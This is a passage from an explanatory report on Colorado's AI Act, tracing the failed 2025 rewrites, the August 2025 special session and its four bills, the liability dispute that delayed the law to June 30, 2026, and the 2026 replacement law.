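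Advocates' objections probably mattered less. Rodriguez said that "both sides were not happy with the bill", and the association of lawyers who represent workers had registered against it. But the AFL-CIO was neutral, and Scherer seemed resigned to the bill. Labor and consumer groups could also accept the bill's failure, since that left the stronger 2024 law in place.

Rodriguez refused even a short delay. The Denver Gazette noted that if the committee had adopted the April date, the full Senate might have changed it to January 2027. Killing the bill removed that risk and kept pressure on industry to negotiate. Rodriguez gave a simpler reason after the session in KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025). He said the problem was reaching agreement: "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that." He also said he would bring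 the two sides together again within weeks.

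## The August 2025 special session and the five-month delay

Rodriguez had said in May that he would bring the two sides together again within weeks, but Governor Polis set the timetable. On August 6, 2025, he called a special session to start on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap, and added the Colorado AI Act to the agenda. Over six days lawmakers considered four bills to rewrite, narrow or repeal the law, but they only delayed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

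### Why Polis put the AI law on a budget agenda

On July 4, President Donald Trump signed H.R. 1, a federal tax and spending law. Colorado's tax code follows federal changes automatically, so the state lost over $1.2 billion in expected revenue. In *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly*, Polis (2025) put the resulting deficit at $783 million and estimated that the AI law would cost state agencies nearly $5 million a year. Some of that cost would fall in the fiscal year already under way, because the law was due to take effect the following February.

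The AI law's cost was less than 1% of the deficit, so it is unlikely to have been Polis's main reason for putting the law on the special session's agenda. Timing was a better reason, since the law would take effect only weeks into the 2026 session. He had also wanted a delay since May. A special session can deal only with the subjects the governor lists. Polis's wording, "adjustments and reductions" to the law's effects on businesses and governments, allowed anything from a new effective date to a repeal.

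Titone called the cost argument "disingenuous", according to KSJD's *Polis Calls Special Session to Address Budget Crisis, AI Law* (2025). She asked why a law that had no cost to the state in 2024 suddenly had one. She also pointed out that Polis had supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

Rodriguez did not want the special session to take up the AI law. He told Axios, in *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, that the issue would be "distracting" and too "messy" for a short session, and that opponents were really trying "to kill my policy". He had planned to negotiate over the summer and introduce a bill in January. He also opposed any delay to the law, fearing it would only prolong the talks.

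His allies at CDT, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Towards Justice, a workers' rights group, agreed. They told legislators in a joint brief that "delaying implementation would reward" what they saw as industry's habit of changing its demands. Business groups wanted more time but disagreed on how to use it. Loren Furman, who leads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, told Andrews that her members had different ideas of a "friendly" bill (*Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*).

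### The four bills

Some early coverage used provisional bill numbers. Route Fifty's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* (2025), for example, calls HB25B-1009 "House Bill 25B-4", which is easy to confuse with Rodriguez's SB25B-004. The table uses the final numbers and describes each bill as it was introduced.

| Bill | Sponsors and backers | Kept or added | Cut | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
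| SB25B-004, the "AI Sunshine Act" | Rodriguez and Titone; unions, the ACLU of Colorado and consumer groups | Notices before and after decisions; a right to correct data; joint liability for developers and deployers | Duty of reasonable care, risk programs, impact assessments, appeals | February 1, 2026 |
| HB25B-1008 | Democrats William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, with a senator from each party; the Colorado Independent AI Coalition and Ibotta, a Denver shopping app | Notice to people dealing with an AI system instead of a human; enforcement through existing law | Nearly all of the 2024 duties | Mostly January 1, 2027 |
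| HB25B-1009 | Republicans | The 2024 duties, but only for employment and public safety | All other decisions; businesses with under 250 employees or $5 million in revenue; local governments with under 100,000 residents | August 1, 2027 |
| SB25B-008 | Republican Senator Mark Baisley | A statement that discrimination law applies whatever the technology | The whole 2024 law | January 1, 2026 |

Democratic majorities defeated both Republican bills on the first day. A House committee rejected the narrower bill 8–4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and a Senate committee voted 3–2 against advancing Baisley's repeal bill.

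The two surviving bills would have treated a rejected job applicant very differently. Under SB25B-004 as amended in committee (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency*), a Denver company with 200 employees and software that scores applications would have had to tell applicants in advance which product it was using, at what stage it was using it, and who made it. Within 30 days of using the software, the company would have had to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the applicant's score. The applicant could then have checked the data and corrected errors.

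Rodriguez's bill removed much of the paperwork required by the 2024 law but applied more widely. It had no exemption for small companies, and it covered software that was only a "contributing factor" in a decision, whereas the 2024 law required the software to be a "substantial factor". Adam Burrows of the Colorado Independent AI Coalition therefore had some basis for telling the committee that the bill broadened the definition of AI.

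Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association called the list of 20 characteristics "technically infeasible", and the Consumer Technology Association raised the same concern. How fair this objection was depends on the software. A company could easily rank the inputs to a simple scoring formula, but would struggle to rank those of a large language model that reads whole résumés.

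HB25B-1008 would have required notice only if the AI system itself communicated with the consumer. A company whose software scored applications without communicating with applicants would probably not have had to tell them anything. This partly supports the AFL-CIO's description of the bill as "a mirage of consumer protection", quoted in The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). But the bill would also have made developers answerable under Colorado's anti-discrimination act. It would have required AI contractors to cover public bodies' costs if the contractors broke the rules, which may help explain why schools sided with industry.

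At the hearing on HB25B-1008, two officials from the Polis administration said the bill "strikes the right balance". They called the disclosures in Rodriguez's bill infeasible.

### How Rodriguez got his bill to the Senate floor

The Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee voted 4–3 on August 21 to approve SB25B-004, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. HB25B-1008 cleared its House committee 8–5 the same day, with most votes in favor coming from Republicans. Its sponsors cut the bill back on August 22 so that it would only delay the law until October 2026. Lindstedt said a special session was a difficult place to rewrite the law.

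Rodriguez's bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, where Democrats had a 4–3 majority. On Saturday, August 23, he changed the committee's membership, a very unusual step mid-session. He removed Jeff Bridges, a Democrat whom colleagues saw as a possible "no", and added two progressive Democrats, Katie Wallace and Mike Weissman, giving the party a 5–2 majority. Rodriguez attributed the change to the committee's workload, but The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that his real motive was to advance the AI bill.

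He needed both new votes. The committee approved the bill 4–3 on Sunday. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) lists Judy Amabile, the Democratic Senate sponsor of HB25B-1008, as the only Democrat who voted against it. If she and three Republicans had voted "no" on the old committee, the bill would have failed even with Bridges's support.

On Sunday Rodriguez also moved his bill's start date from February to May, saying the state needed time to find out which agencies used AI. It was his first concession on timing. The Senate gave the bill preliminary approval that day. That evening leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of a deal, and the House advanced HB25B-1008 without debate, as a fallback.

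Lawmakers did not release the terms that night. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* that the deal would have simplified the disclosures, let consumers correct their data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Simon writes in *Colorado's AI Act* that Rodriguez had also given up the list of 20 characteristics. That left liability as the main obstacle.

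### Who would pay when the software discriminated

Suppose the Denver company's software marked down older applicants, and a court awarded one of them $100,000 in damages after finding the software vendor 70% at fault and the company 30%. Colorado law normally limits each defendant to its own share, so the vendor would owe $70,000 and the company $30,000.

SB25B-004 would have made the company and the vendor "jointly and severally liable". The applicant could have collected the full $100,000 from either one, and whichever paid would have had to recover the other's share from it. If the company had gone out of business, the vendor would have borne the whole cost.

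The committee's version gave the vendor a narrow defense. The vendor had to prove that the company had misused the software, that the vendor had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically prohibited it. If the company had followed the instructions, the vendor had no such defense. The clause also applied to any "violation of law" that the software facilitated, not just discrimination.

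The joint liability clause would have protected applicants, who can rarely tell whether the fault lies in the software or in how an employer used it. It would also have given vendors a reason to test their products more carefully. Developers objected that they did not deal with applicants or make the decisions. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the clause "harmful" and warned of higher legal risks for all businesses, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). That warning was reasonable, because a company using the software would have owed the full amount if the vendor had gone bankrupt.

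Simon writes that on Sunday Rodriguez removed the vendor's defense during the Senate debate, then tried to withdraw the liability amendment once the deal was failing. The Colorado Sun and Wilson also blame the collapse on liability but do not mention either step. If Simon is right, the companies were rejecting something harsher than the committee's text, and Rodriguez helped cause the breakdown.

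### Who accepted the Sunday terms

Rodriguez said that consumer organizations, educators, labor and business had all accepted the compromise. Representative Javier Mabrey and several lobbyists confirmed to reporters that a deal was pending, and The Colorado Sun (2025) described an agreement that included "some in the tech industry". None of them named the technology or business groups that had agreed.

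The evidence on who rejected the terms is more specific:

- **BSA**, the business software association, said the proposed deal "fell short".
- **The Colorado Chamber of Commerce** urged legislators to vote against the liability clause, so "business" in Rodriguez's list cannot have meant all of it.
- **The largest technology companies** complained through their representatives that negotiators had cut them out, according to KUNC, which does not name the companies.
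- **Some public bodies** also objected to the liability clause, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. They may have worried about paying for a vendor's mistakes.

The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill on August 21 and later welcomed the delay. Neither statement shows whether the association would have accepted Sunday's terms.

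### From a rewrite to a new date

The deal collapsed on the morning of Monday, August 25. After several more hours of talks, Rodriguez replaced his rewrite with an amendment that changed "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026" throughout the existing law. He told the Senate it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone".

By the time the bill left committee, its title covered only measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026", which probably made a longer delay hard to add. The final version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* (2025), kept that title even though the bill no longer increased transparency. Baisley, Lindstedt and Carter had joined as sponsors, and Titone had removed her name in protest, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road".

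The House passed the delay 48–14 on August 26, and the Senate passed it 29–3. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that Democrats cast 12 of the 14 House votes against it and all three in the Senate. Polis signed the bill on August 28, and it took effect on November 25, according to the state's fiscal note (via FastDemocracy).

### Four explanations for the delay

Rodriguez and Titone blamed large technology companies. Rodriguez said the industry had decided "overnight" that it would rather go back to the 2024 law, and Titone said the companies "do not want any liability". The timing and BSA's statement fit their account. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025), written for the research institute Data & Society, makes the same case and links Colorado to other states where industry had fought AI bills. That pattern makes the explanation more plausible, but it does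 not show what happened between Sunday night and Monday morning. Rodriguez and Titone were parties to the failed talks, and their account leaves out the objections from the Chamber and public bodies.

Polis and business groups argued for the delay mainly on grounds of cost and haste. They cited a $5 million cost estimate for state agencies. Moving the date to June 30, the last day of the fiscal year, pushed most of that expense out of the year with the deficit. The strongest support for the argument about haste came from Democrats who had no interest in helping the industry's case, including Rodriguez, who had warned that a few days were too short to reach a deal. But the two sides had already negotiated for more than a year without settling who should be liable.

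Divisions among Democrats are the best-documented explanation. Democrats sponsored both leading bills, and Rodriguez had to change a committee's membership to advance his own. The party held 23 of the 35 Senate seats, so if Republicans had stayed united against the rewrite, six Democratic defections would have defeated it. The Sum & Substance reported that the sponsors saw no way to pass it in the Senate. Industry lobbyists may still have had influence by persuading some of the doubters. Amabile, for example, complained of "every single little fiefdom of stakeholder groups" fighting each other and worried about unintended consequences.

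Simon argues that industry won little. He points out that every duty in the 2024 law survived and that Rodriguez had already offered to wait until May. Compared with that offer, opponents gained only about two extra months. The text of the delay bill supports his point about the duties. But technology groups had asked for more time to change the law, and they got a full regular session to do it.

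### What happened in 2026

Simon also predicted that wholesale changes would become "practically impossible" as the new date approached, but the legislature still made them. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law, and enforcement was then suspended. Legislators gave final approval to a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on May 12, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Polis signed it two days later.

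The replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, keeps consumer notices but drops impact assessments and risk programs, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It also settles the August dispute over liability largely in developers' favor. According to Capitol Releases, developers and deployers are each liable for their own share of the fault, and only for intended uses of the system. In the example above, the vendor would still owe $70,000 if the company could not pay.

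Rodriguez said he was "not happy" that the new bill was less comprehensive. He told a Senate committee that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending, Westword reported. The new law requires the attorney general to write rules, and those rules were also in dispute by autumn 2026.
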